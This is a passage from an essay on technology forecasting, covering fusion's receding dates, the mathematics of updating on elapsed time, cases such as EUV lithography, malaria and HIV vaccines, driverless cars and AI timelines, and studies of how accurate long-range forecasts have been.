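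Fusion forecasters know much more than that, including roughly how long it takes to design and build a large machine. Turchi also observed that electric rocket propulsion developed at its own pace, because engineers could quickly build and test one version after another. He fears that fusion machines are too large and expensive for this. If he is right, elapsed time is a better guide to fusion than to most technologies, but it is still useful only when forecasters have nothing better.

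Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that Gott assumes without justification that the human race will end. Applied to fusion, his argument assumes that the wait will end, as does the gamma model, but the joke is that it never will. Suppose instead that the forecaster had given a 10% chance in 1955 that fusion power would never work, and used the gamma model for the other 90%. The model gives a 30% chance of 70 years without success, so the long wait has raised the chance of "never" to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or 27%, which still leaves eventual success more likely.

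### Why an unbiased date moves later

A forecaster who gives a median date thinks the event is equally likely to happen before or after that date. Each year that passes without the event rules out some of the earlier possibilities, so the median moves later. Suppose fusion is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 60 years, which puts the median at year 30. If ten years pass without it, 50 equally likely years remain, and the median moves to year 35.

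A forecast can be reasonable even if it will probably be pushed back, because an early arrival would move it much further in the other direction. Fusion was forecast to have one chance in six of arriving in the first ten years, at year 5 on average, and five chances in six of not arriving by then, which would move the forecast to year 35. The average of these is 5/6 + 175/6 = 30, the original forecast. Anyone who looks only at technologies that have not arrived sees only the delays.

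*Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a forum post on the mathematics, proves that if an event could have happened at any moment, a rational forecaster whose only news is that it hasn't happened yet must become steadily surer that it will miss its deadline. The chance of a miss depends on the total hazard between now and the deadline, which shrinks every day. With a constant hazard, a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of a miss should raise it to 89% when half the time has gone.

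How fast the date recedes depends on what the forecaster believes. All four forecasters in the table start with a median of 30 years, and each revises correctly.

| Belief about the arrival | Wait after 20 years without success | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years after the start | 10 years | 0 |
| Equally likely at any time in the next 60 years | 20 years | 0.5 |
| The same known chance every year | 30 years | 1 |
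| The same unknown chance every year (gamma model) | 50 years | 2 |

The slip rates found for fusion, from 0.57 to 0.95 depending on the method and period, are well within this range, so they are not evidence of bias by themselves. A planner who always underestimates the remaining time by half has a slip rate of 0.5, but so does the second forecaster in the table, who is honest and well informed.

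### Plans with stages

The comparison with an atom fails when a forecast includes a plan with stages. An atom has no halfway point on its way to decaying, but David Rose's 1968 forecast had two stages, and the American Act of 1980 called for an engineering test machine ten years before the working plant. Completing a stage brings the project closer to its end, so the forecast of the time remaining should get shorter.

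This is true even if each stage is as unpredictable as the decay of an atom. Suppose a plan has five stages, each lasting six years on average, with a yearly chance of finishing that stays the same however long the stage has already run. The average wait is 30 years until the first stage finishes, then 24, and so on down to six. The chance of finishing the whole plan in any given year also rises as stages are completed, as in the forum post's example of a country with 160 nuclear warheads that must build a 161st before it can have 200. A team that has finished several stages and still says 30 years must have added new stages or lengthened the old ones.

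Fusion physicists did finish stages, as the rise in the triple product shows, yet the typical forecast in Takeda's survey moved further away during the 1990s. The forecasters may have had good reasons, since physicists were discovering how much else a power plant needs. That would satisfy the LessWrong commenter, who objected to people postponing a date without changing their hypotheses. It also means that the earlier plans underestimated the work, so bad luck cannot excuse them.

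Some dates are easier to defend because they depended on funding. The 1976 plan's reference programme put a demonstration plant 22 years after the start of serious funding. If that funding never starts, the plant stays 22 years away, and the planners have made no error. This defence applies less to ITER, whose planned start was as far off in 2024 as in 2006, although its members had been building it for much of that time.

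### How to test for bias

A fair test needs many technologies, including the ones that arrived. If 1,000 technologies in 1955 each had a constant chance of arriving per year and a median wait of 30 years, and forecasters always gave that median, about 500 would arrive by 1985, another 250 by 2015, and roughly 200 would still be missing in 2025. The forecasters for those 200 would have missed every date that had come due, and people would joke about them. Yet half of the technologies would have arrived by the date forecast in 1955, and half of those still missing in 1985 would have arrived by the date forecast then.

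Over many unbiased forecasts, about half of the technologies should arrive by their median dates. If forecasters named median dates for 20 unrelated technologies, the chance of five or fewer arriving in time would be about 2%. Fusion forecasts can't provide such a test, however many there are, because they all predict the same event. If the first plant starts running in 2041, every forecast of an earlier year will be wrong, so the 45 publications in Takeda's survey are closer to one independent test than to 45.

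The choice of forecasts matters as much as the number. Best-case dates, such as those in Richard Post's 1971 optimist's timetable, should fail more than half the time, and a conditional forecast counts only if its condition was met. The tester has to pick forecasts by when people made them, without looking at how they turned out, and then wait until all the predicted dates have passed. Famous predictions are a poor sample because, as one participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out, the predictions people repeat tend to be the more extreme ones.

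Passing the test does not make a forecaster useful, though. Ord shows that someone who always expects a thing to last as long again as it already has will guess too low half the time and too high the other half, whatever the true pattern of lifetimes. If fusion arrives 80 years after research began, a forecaster using Turchi's rule would have predicted it 60 years too early in year 10 and 60 years too late in year 70. Half of the forecaster's yearly dates would be early and half late, so a test for bias also has to measure how large the errors are.

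## Have other technologies that seemed always years away arrived?

People stop joking that a technology is always years away once they can buy it, so the joke applies only to technologies that have not arrived. Gallium arsenide chips and electric rocket engines once had the same reputation as fusion, but the evidence for that is mostly engineers' memories. Dated forecasts survive for a few other technologies, so we can measure how late those technologies were and examine what changed before they arrived.

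### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength, and engineers knew by the 1980s that the wavelength of deep ultraviolet light would eventually be too long. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a short enough wavelength, but air and glass absorb it. Today's EUV machines make the light by hitting 50,000 drops of tin a second with a laser, then guide it through a vacuum with mirrors.

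*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes early skepticism about the technology. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented images made with extreme ultraviolet light, and the audience seemed unwilling to believe them. The same year, reviewers for the US government gave a similar proposal from AT&T Bell Laboratories an "extremely negative" review and wrote that chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micron.

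In 1997 Intel and its partners formed a consortium and committed $250 million to research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography at three US national laboratories. They aimed to have a machine ready for chip factories in 2004. The companies that hoped to sell the machines, ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon of Japan, gave later dates, as did a customer, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. New Electronics' *ASML claims EUV sales technology progress* quotes Maria Marced, president of TSMC Europe, as saying in 2012 that the company expected to fix the problems within two years. The first products containing chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019.

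| When | Forecast | Horizon | Actual wait until 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1997 | Consortium: a factory-ready machine in 2004 | 7 years | 22 years |
| Mid-2000s | ASML, Nikon and Canon: production-ready machines by 2009 | about 4 years | about 14 years |
| 2012 | TSMC: problems fixed by 2014 | 2 years | 7 years |

Each forecast put the wait at about 30% of its actual length. The forecast date moved from 2004 to 2014 in 15 years, a slip rate of 0.67, between the two straight-line trends in Takeda's survey of fusion forecasts (0.57 and 0.75). A technology's forecast date can therefore slip about as fast as fusion's has and the technology can still arrive. This is based on only three forecasts, though, and they concern slightly different events. If the arrival is dated to 2013, when ASML shipped its first production machine, the 1997 forecast was nine years early instead of fifteen.

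According to the industry's roadmap in the mid-1990s, chipmakers would need a new kind of lithography by 2005 to keep shrinking circuits on schedule. But engineers found ways to print finer patterns with deep ultraviolet light, much as network engineers extended the life of IPv4 with NAT, and the deadline passed without harm. In 2005 several researchers declared EUV "headed for failure", and a keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with it. The US defence research agency DARPA ended its lithography programme the same year, after spending about $1 billion.

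Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, which left ASML to develop it alone and short of cash. In 2012 its biggest customers funded the research in return for shares, with Intel committing $4 billion and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each. ASML also agreed to buy Cymer, the Californian company that developed its light sources, and the two worked with the German laser maker Trumpf on the last large problem, the power of the light. A weak source exposes too few wafers an hour for a factory to make money. After Marced's two years had passed, New Electronics reported that some development machines were running at half the 250-watt target.

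ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older deep ultraviolet light and nine with EUV. Even so, in March 2016 Intel would not name a date for adopting EUV, according to Shilov (2016) in *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time*. In February 2019 Hogan (2019) reported in *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Is* that speakers at the field's main conference finally considered it ready for production. The price had also risen, from the $15 million to $20 million per machine that sellers quoted in 2001 to $120 million for the first preproduction machine in 2010.

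### Two vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) approved its first malaria vaccine in October 2021. Gavi's *It Took 35 years to Get a Malaria Vaccine. Why?* attributes the delay to the parasite's complex biology and a lack of urgency and funding. The malaria vaccine has no series of dated forecasts like the one for EUV, so the best measure of the delay is the time between milestones.

The malaria vaccine RTS,S had its first successful challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to malaria, in 1997, according to the Center for Global Development. Walgate reports in *Malaria vaccines get real* that it prevented 58% of severe cases in young children in a 2004 trial in Mozambique. The last large trials ended by 2015, but the WHO then asked for more pilot studies because some vaccinated children had developed meningitis, although it did not think the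 vaccine was responsible. The cases came from only two trial sites, were of different types and did not follow the timing of the doses. RTS,S spent 23 years in 25 trials and pilot studies, according to *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner*, an article in Works in Progress.

So about 24 of the 35 years came after the vaccine had first worked in people. A forecaster in 1997 who considered only whether the science was ready would have named a date far too early, because most of the remaining wait depended on who would pay for trials and how much evidence the WHO would want. The vaccine gives only partial protection, and no malaria vaccine yet reliably stops infection. Even so, its introduction prevented about one in eight deaths among eligible young children, according to the American Association of Immunologists' *Outsmarting Malaria*.

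The best-known forecast of an HIV vaccine was wrong, and accounts of it differ. On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. In the text of her statement, which McGinnis (1984) sent to colleagues, she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". NZPA-Reuter's *Researchers claim A.I.D.S. breakthrough* reported that a vaccine "might be developed within two years". These are different forecasts, because a vaccine can enter trials on time and then fail in them.

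Heckler later gave the newspaper's version in an interview on a National History Day website. She recalled asking Robert Gallo, the scientist behind the discovery, when a vaccine would be available. He said two years, which she called "totally incorrect". She explained that nobody then knew how much trouble the virus's replication would cause. The science journalist Judith Randal questioned the two-year claim in a column at the time, according to MIT Technology Review. In 2024 The Spokesman-Review called Heckler "woefully wrong" about the vaccine, and no HIV vaccine has yet reached the public.

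A malaria vaccine arrived in 2021, when there was still no HIV vaccine, although HIV had looked like the easier problem in 1984. By then scientists had identified the virus and had a working blood test, and Heckler had called AIDS the government's "number-one priority". Malaria researchers had known their parasite since Alphonse Laveran drew it in 1880, but they had little money or attention. Knowing the cause of a disease, even with political backing, was evidently a poor guide to how long a vaccine would take.

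### Driverless cars

In 2016 several large car companies said they would have Level 4 cars on the market by 2021. A Level 4 car drives itself without a human ready to take over, but only in places and conditions its makers have approved. Ari Allyn-Feuer, an AI engineer, predicted that year that the companies would fail because of "the long tail of unusual situations". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list this forecast among their successful predictions. They chose the list to show their skill and admit that Allyn-Feuer's other predictions turned out less well, so the list is weak evidence about sceptics in general.

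The sceptic was right about the car companies, but their date was less absurd than it looked in 2021. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a small driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. It has since expanded to several other American cities, and its own analyses have found that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

Some of the service's remaining limits come from the unusual situations that Allyn-Feuer had in mind. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country, though its cars kept running on city streets. The 2016 forecast was about right if arrival means a small service in one city, but several years too early if it means a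 large commercial service. A car that can handle any road has not arrived.

### Human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala found that, for decades, people who put a date on human-level AI tended to pick one about 20 years away. Researchers surveyed in the 2010s were more cautious. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts began a larger series of surveys in 2016, and the median date in the first was 2061. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median in the 2023 survey was 2047. Over those seven years, the horizon fell from 45 years to 24, and the predicted date moved two years earlier for each year that passed, a slip rate of −2.

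In June 2026 the median expert on another panel put artificial general intelligence (AGI), a similar idea, at 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That is again 24 years away, but it doesn't show that forecasts for AI are receding as those for fusion have. The panel was not made up of the people who answered the 2023 survey, and the institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, supposing that this happens before 2100. Agreement could come some time after AGI does. The institute puts its questions to the same panel repeatedly, so later rounds will better show whether people are changing their minds.

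Recent shorter-range AI forecasts have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
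|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
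| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row comes from the survey that AI Impacts later published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its respondents had published at leading AI conferences, and their median forecast for solving a problem of that kind, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 28 years too late. Todd was more optimistic but gave only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

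Todd's own early forecasts were too slow, largely because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024. It was unclear whether this would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The people who fitted curves to Google's IPv6 data had made the opposite mistake of trusting the latest change in the growth rate too much, so no rule about recent changes would have worked in both cases.

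The record covers only 18 months and mostly concerns test scores and revenue, which all rose with the same progress, so it is closer to one test than to many. Todd also points out that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on economic output or employment yet. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

Forecasts of full human-level AI are unresolved and still differ widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has some of the earliest dates. In November 2026 all of the forecasters expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening by the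 end of 2028. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They revised their dates mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, which had a probability below 4% in their own model. That is a reason to take the new evidence seriously but also to doubt the model, and Lifland and colleagues say they had not worked out why it failed.

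The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Full automation is a harder test than a superhuman AI researcher, so part of the gap comes from the definitions. When both were asked whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put it at more than 50%. If no such AI exists by then, that will favor Erdil's forecast but won't prove Kokotajlo's wrong, because both gave that outcome a good chance.

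### Could anyone have seen the arrivals coming?

In hindsight there seem to have been plenty of signs that EUV would arrive, but each looks weaker when compared with cases that turned out differently. Its engineers were raising the power of the light source towards a known target, its customers had committed $6 billion, and the alternative was getting expensive.

Fusion physicists also tracked a measure of progress, the triple product, but its 40,000-fold rise has not led to a power station. The power of the light source was a better guide for EUV because by 2012 the source was the last major technical hurdle. In 2005 the hurdles had also included defect-free masks, protection for the masks, durable mirrors and better light-sensitive coatings, and a forecaster who watched only the light's power would have missed them. A rising number is therefore most useful when little else remains to be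 solved. Even then it did not give a good date, since TSMC expected in 2012 to need two years and needed seven.

Companies also invested in the methods that lost. IBM and NTT worked for years on X-ray proximity lithography, which prints with X-rays through a mask held close to the silicon, and Canon invested heavily in it. Nikon bet on electron beams until 2005. ASML's customers made their big investment only after a research centre in New York State had made test chips with an ASML machine and Samsung had received another. Their investment was a better sign than the earlier bets that the technology would succeed, but partly because they could already see that the machine worked. Microsoft's contract with Helion is more like the earlier bets, because Microsoft signed it before any Helion machine had produced net electricity.

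The 2005 deadline for EUV passed without it because engineers found a workaround, as they did with NAT when IPv4 addresses ran short. Pressure to adopt EUV returned only when its workaround became expensive. NAT has not become expensive in the same way, and the price of an IPv4 address has fallen well below its 2021 peak. The malaria vaccine had no deadline and still arrived, though very slowly.

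The strongest evidence that these signs look more reliable in hindsight than they were is a ranking from 1997. That year SEMATECH, a US chip industry consortium, asked a task force to identify the most likely successors to deep ultraviolet lithography. The task force ranked EUV fourth, behind X-ray proximity, electron-beam and ion-beam methods, none of which became the industry's next method. Intel backed EUV the same year, which now looks prescient, but different companies were backing different methods, so one of them was likely to look prescient whatever happened.

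Long lists of unsolved problems can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They split the question into ten necessary steps, gave each a probability between 16% and 95%, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. They concede that a framework of this kind is almost bound to give low odds. EUV researchers listed six unsolved problems in the mid-2000s and went on to solve all of them. Giving each problem a 60% chance of being solved and multiplying the probabilities would have put the odds of that at about 5%.

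Multiplying the probabilities is right only if each one already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to estimate theirs that way, but it is hard to do by judgment. A company that has solved four problems has usually shown that it has the money and skill for the fifth, so its later chances should be much higher than they looked at the start. The same reasoning applies to fusion, which also has a long list of remaining problems. But EUV was chosen as an example because it succeeded. The three methods ranked above it also had obstacles, and low odds would have been right for each.

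It is unclear whether anyone has counted how many long-delayed technologies eventually arrive. A fair count would start from lists that people drew up before they knew the outcome, and would follow every entry to its end. SEMATECH's list is a tiny example. One of its four technologies arrived, but the four were rivals for the same job and the industry hardly needed more than one. Choosing cases from memory would give too high a share, because people remember EUV and the malaria vaccine for having arrived, while choosing them from jokes about technologies that never arrive would give a share of zero.

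People also don't make the joke about technologies they have abandoned. Nobody says that X-ray proximity lithography is always ten years away, because IBM and NTT gave it up and the forecasts stopped. The joke applies only to a technology that is unfinished and that someone still thinks is worth pursuing. Fusion has met both conditions for about 70 years, and an HIV vaccine for more than 40.

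## How accurate are long-range technology forecasts, and which methods do better?

Several researchers have measured how often technology forecasts come true by checking every entry in old lists, including the forgotten ones. For forecasts made more than ten years ahead, the accuracy rates they found range from 14% to 76%, and much of the difference comes from what each researcher accepted as correct.

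### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Kahn's biographer called the book "the fundamental text" of futurology, according to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

After the century ended, Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, gave the list of 100 forecasts to eight reviewers, who judged fewer than half of them good and timely. Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields, such as materials, defence, health and transport. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, but fewer than half in the other fields were.

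Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because in 1967 its capabilities were already rising steadily and its costs falling, so a forecaster could extend the trends. But other fields had trends too. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argued that someone in 1966 who projected past progress would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. Extending trends therefore worked in one field and failed in others, and a forecaster in 1967 had no sure way to tell which fields would keep up their pace.

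*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found a similar overall rate. Fewer than half of the predictions it examined, all by Americans, had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions of a technology's effects on society were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

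### Counting a date as right

Albright's panel judged whether something had happened by 2000. When a forecast names a year, a researcher can also measure how close that year was. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as correct if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38% to 39% of the time, and longer ones only 14%. The study excluded horizons above 20 years as outliers, so the 14% is weak evidence for the accuracy of the forecasts people usually make about fusion.

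A later study funded by Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), evaluated 435 checkable forecasts, all with horizons of ten years or more. They came from 16 documents dated 1964 to 2000, including United Nations population projections, NASA plans and Kahn and Wiener's book. About 35% of the forecasts succeeded, with rates of 37% for technology, 41% for population and 19% for the economy.

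The success rate was similar at all horizons, at 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But the 30% rule allows larger errors at longer horizons. The window for a correct forecast is six years wide for a ten-year forecast and 18 years wide for a 30-year one. Similar success rates therefore mean that the errors, measured in years, grew with the horizon. Under this rule, the 2023 forecast date in Takeda's survey of fusion forecasts, about 2041, would count as correct if a demonstration plant started at any time from about 2036 to 2046.

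Mullins reports that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, but the test behind this claim can't support it. Mullins calculated that guesses would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that guesses and events fall at random within fixed spans of years, and then tested only whether each method's success rate was clearly below 21%. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, which is too close to 21% to be sure that they were worse than guessing, but is no evidence that they were better.

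### Why the military forecasts scored higher

The highest overall score is an average of 0.76 out of 1, from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They extracted 81 statements, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided", from five works from 1991 to 2000 that described warfare in about 2020. One of the works was a novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army rated the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the ratings differed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the subject best.

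A statement earned full marks if, by 2020, a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world, even if no army had adopted it. An early arrival counted as a success, whereas Fye's rule would have failed a forecast for 2020 if the technology had appeared in 2005. Partial credit raised the score a little, although the judges' final marks were 0 or 1 for 71 of the 81 statements. Kott and Perconti excluded vague statements and did not check how many of the technologies were already close to working in the 1990s.

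| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way to it | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | Happened in time, in the judges' view | Under half |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, mostly short-range | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts of ten years or more | Within 30% of the horizon, or within a stated range | 35% |
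| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for about 2020 | A working system exists | 76% |

Kott and Perconti offer a still more generous measure, by which 89% of the statements were correct. Under this measure, a forecast is correct if it identified a line of research that had advanced and that people were still pursuing. A 1970 prediction that fusion plants would run by 2000 would count as correct, because fusion research has advanced and governments and investors still fund it. The measure may help a research manager choose what to fund, but a utility cannot use it to judge when to expect a power plant.

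Kott and Perconti's results do support Albright's division between fields. Forecasts about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87 for accuracy, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but they say the reasons for it are far from obvious. A fusion plant is a physical technology like those in the second group, which is a reason to expect forecasts about it to be less accurate.

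### How often were the dates too early?

Fye and colleagues and Mullins both report that forecast dates were too early about as often as they were too late. This doesn't necessarily contradict the record of large projects, because an error in years can be measured only for events that have happened. In Mullins's main analysis, 236 of the 423 forecast events had happened. Many of the other 187 may still happen, and the dates forecast for those were too early. Others were not about timing, such as a forecast that a region would keep its share of the world's population.

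If about half of the 236 dates and all 187 of the others were too early, then 72% of the forecasts were too early. The true share is probably between 50% and 72%.

The average error can be misleading for the expert forecasts, nearly all of which come from a survey that the RAND Corporation published in 1964. Only 19 of their 58 events had happened, and those came about six years earlier than forecast on average, which makes the experts look too cautious. The average leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, because nobody can yet say how late those events will be. A study of fusion dates that used this method today would find no errors, because fusion power has not arrived.

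William Halal's TechCast project asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti report that its average errors at a ten-year horizon were +3 and −1 years. These errors are much smaller than the other studies would suggest, but experts also appear to have judged when each technology had reached 30%, and lenient judgements could have made the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

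### Vague wording, generous judges and missing data

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined such studies and concluded that we can learn little from them. Many forecasts are too vague to score. For example, the RAND survey predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

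A precise forecast can be hard to check for lack of data. Kahn and Wiener predicted that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources to check this against, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted from age 15.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. When half of someone's predictions come true, 50% confidence was about right and 90% was far too high. Without a simple method for comparison, a high score could reflect either skill or easy questions. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random-guess benchmarks in the studies by Fye's group and Mullins.

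Mullins's team judged 761 forecasts clear enough to check but could settle only 435, of which 152 (35%) succeeded. If the 326 unsettled forecasts had all failed, the success rate would be 20%, and if they had all succeeded, it would be 63%. The true rate is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the 35% has a much wider margin of error than its sample size suggests.

Judges have a lot of discretion even over forecasts they can settle. In a 2010 review, Ray Kurzweil rated 86% of his own predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. The programmer Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions strictly and gave them 7%, partly because Kurzweil tends to round up facts in his own favour. Some of the gap may come from grading different predictions, but no plausible difference in difficulty would explain all of it.

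### Do experts or trend lines do better?

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave more accurate dates than qualitative ones. Mullins's results seem consistent with this.

| Method | Documents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 3 | 48% |
| Describing a trend in words | 1 | 41% |
| Computer models | 5 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 4 | 30% |
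| Asking experts | 1 | 16% |

Two of these five methods come from a single document, so the table partly compares documents rather than methods. Among the three documents that extended measured trends, a NASA outlook for space succeeded 68% of the time, a UN projection of city populations 43%, and a UN forecast for agriculture 20%. Without the NASA document, the trend method does no better than computer models. NASA also paid for much of the work in the field it was forecasting.

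Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Mullins's data don't support the claim about experts, since about 67% of the events forecast from measured trends had happened, compared with 33% of those forecast by experts.

Experts seem to be too optimistic about their own specialities. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy studied a 1993 German and a 1998 Austrian Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's answers. In both surveys, people who rated themselves top experts in a topic tended to be the most optimistic about it. Tichy attributes this to their involvement in the work and their underestimation of how hard it is to put a technology into practice and get it widely adopted.

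The best evidence that expertise can help over 25 years comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability that certain countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about changes in national borders. By 2022 all the dates had passed, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

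They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. For comparison, they scored an imaginary forecaster who gave every country the average rate at which the event turned out to occur, which nobody could have known in advance.

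| Question and horizon | Average rate for every country | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast more accurately than the others, but specialists in border disputes did not. One proliferation specialist wrote in 1997 that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away", and it tested its first bomb nine years later, within that range.

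Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Only three countries on the nuclear list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status, and the 1988 group had four specialists. The researchers also chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance.

The specialists exaggerated the risk of proliferation less than the other forecasters did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate it because it makes their field look important. The specialists had been promised anonymity and had no budget at stake, unlike most people who publish dates for fusion. An anonymous survey asking fusion physicists for probabilities would help test how much of their field's optimism comes from forecasting for an audience.

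### Reference-class forecasting

People who know the planning fallacy can correct for it by starting from the record of similar projects. Kahneman and Tversky set out a procedure in their 1977 paper:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one.
2. Find out how those cases turned out, including the spread as well as the average.
3. Make an ordinary estimate for the new case from its own details.
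4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted outcomes in the past.
5. Move the estimate towards the average of the class, and move it further the less predictable the outcomes are.

Tetlock's comparison suggests why the last three steps matter. The forecaster who gave every country the average rate took only the first two steps and, even with the advantage of hindsight, was still less accurate than the specialists on nuclear weapons.

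One obvious reference class for fusion is other energy technologies. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) found in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* that energy technologies took between 20 and almost 70 years to go from invention to wide use. If research in the early 1950s counts as the invention of fusion power, fusion has already taken as long as the slowest of them. But the class includes only technologies that reached wide use, so it does not show how many never did.

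The starting point could also be the first fusion gain above 1, in 2022, which would put wide use between 2042 and about 2092. Nuclear fission is a closer comparison. Physicists ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, a Soviet plant at Obninsk sent power to the grid in 1954, and fission supplied about a tenth of the world's electricity by the early 1980s. At the same pace from 2022, fusion would reach the grid in 2034 and supply a tenth of the world's electricity in the early 2060s.

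That comparison probably makes fusion look more advanced than it is. The 1942 reactor sustained its own reaction, whereas the 2022 experiment released about 1% of the energy it drew from the grid. By a stricter standard, fusion has not yet reached the milestone from which to start counting. The choice of starting point changes the answer by decades, and the data don't show which choice is right.

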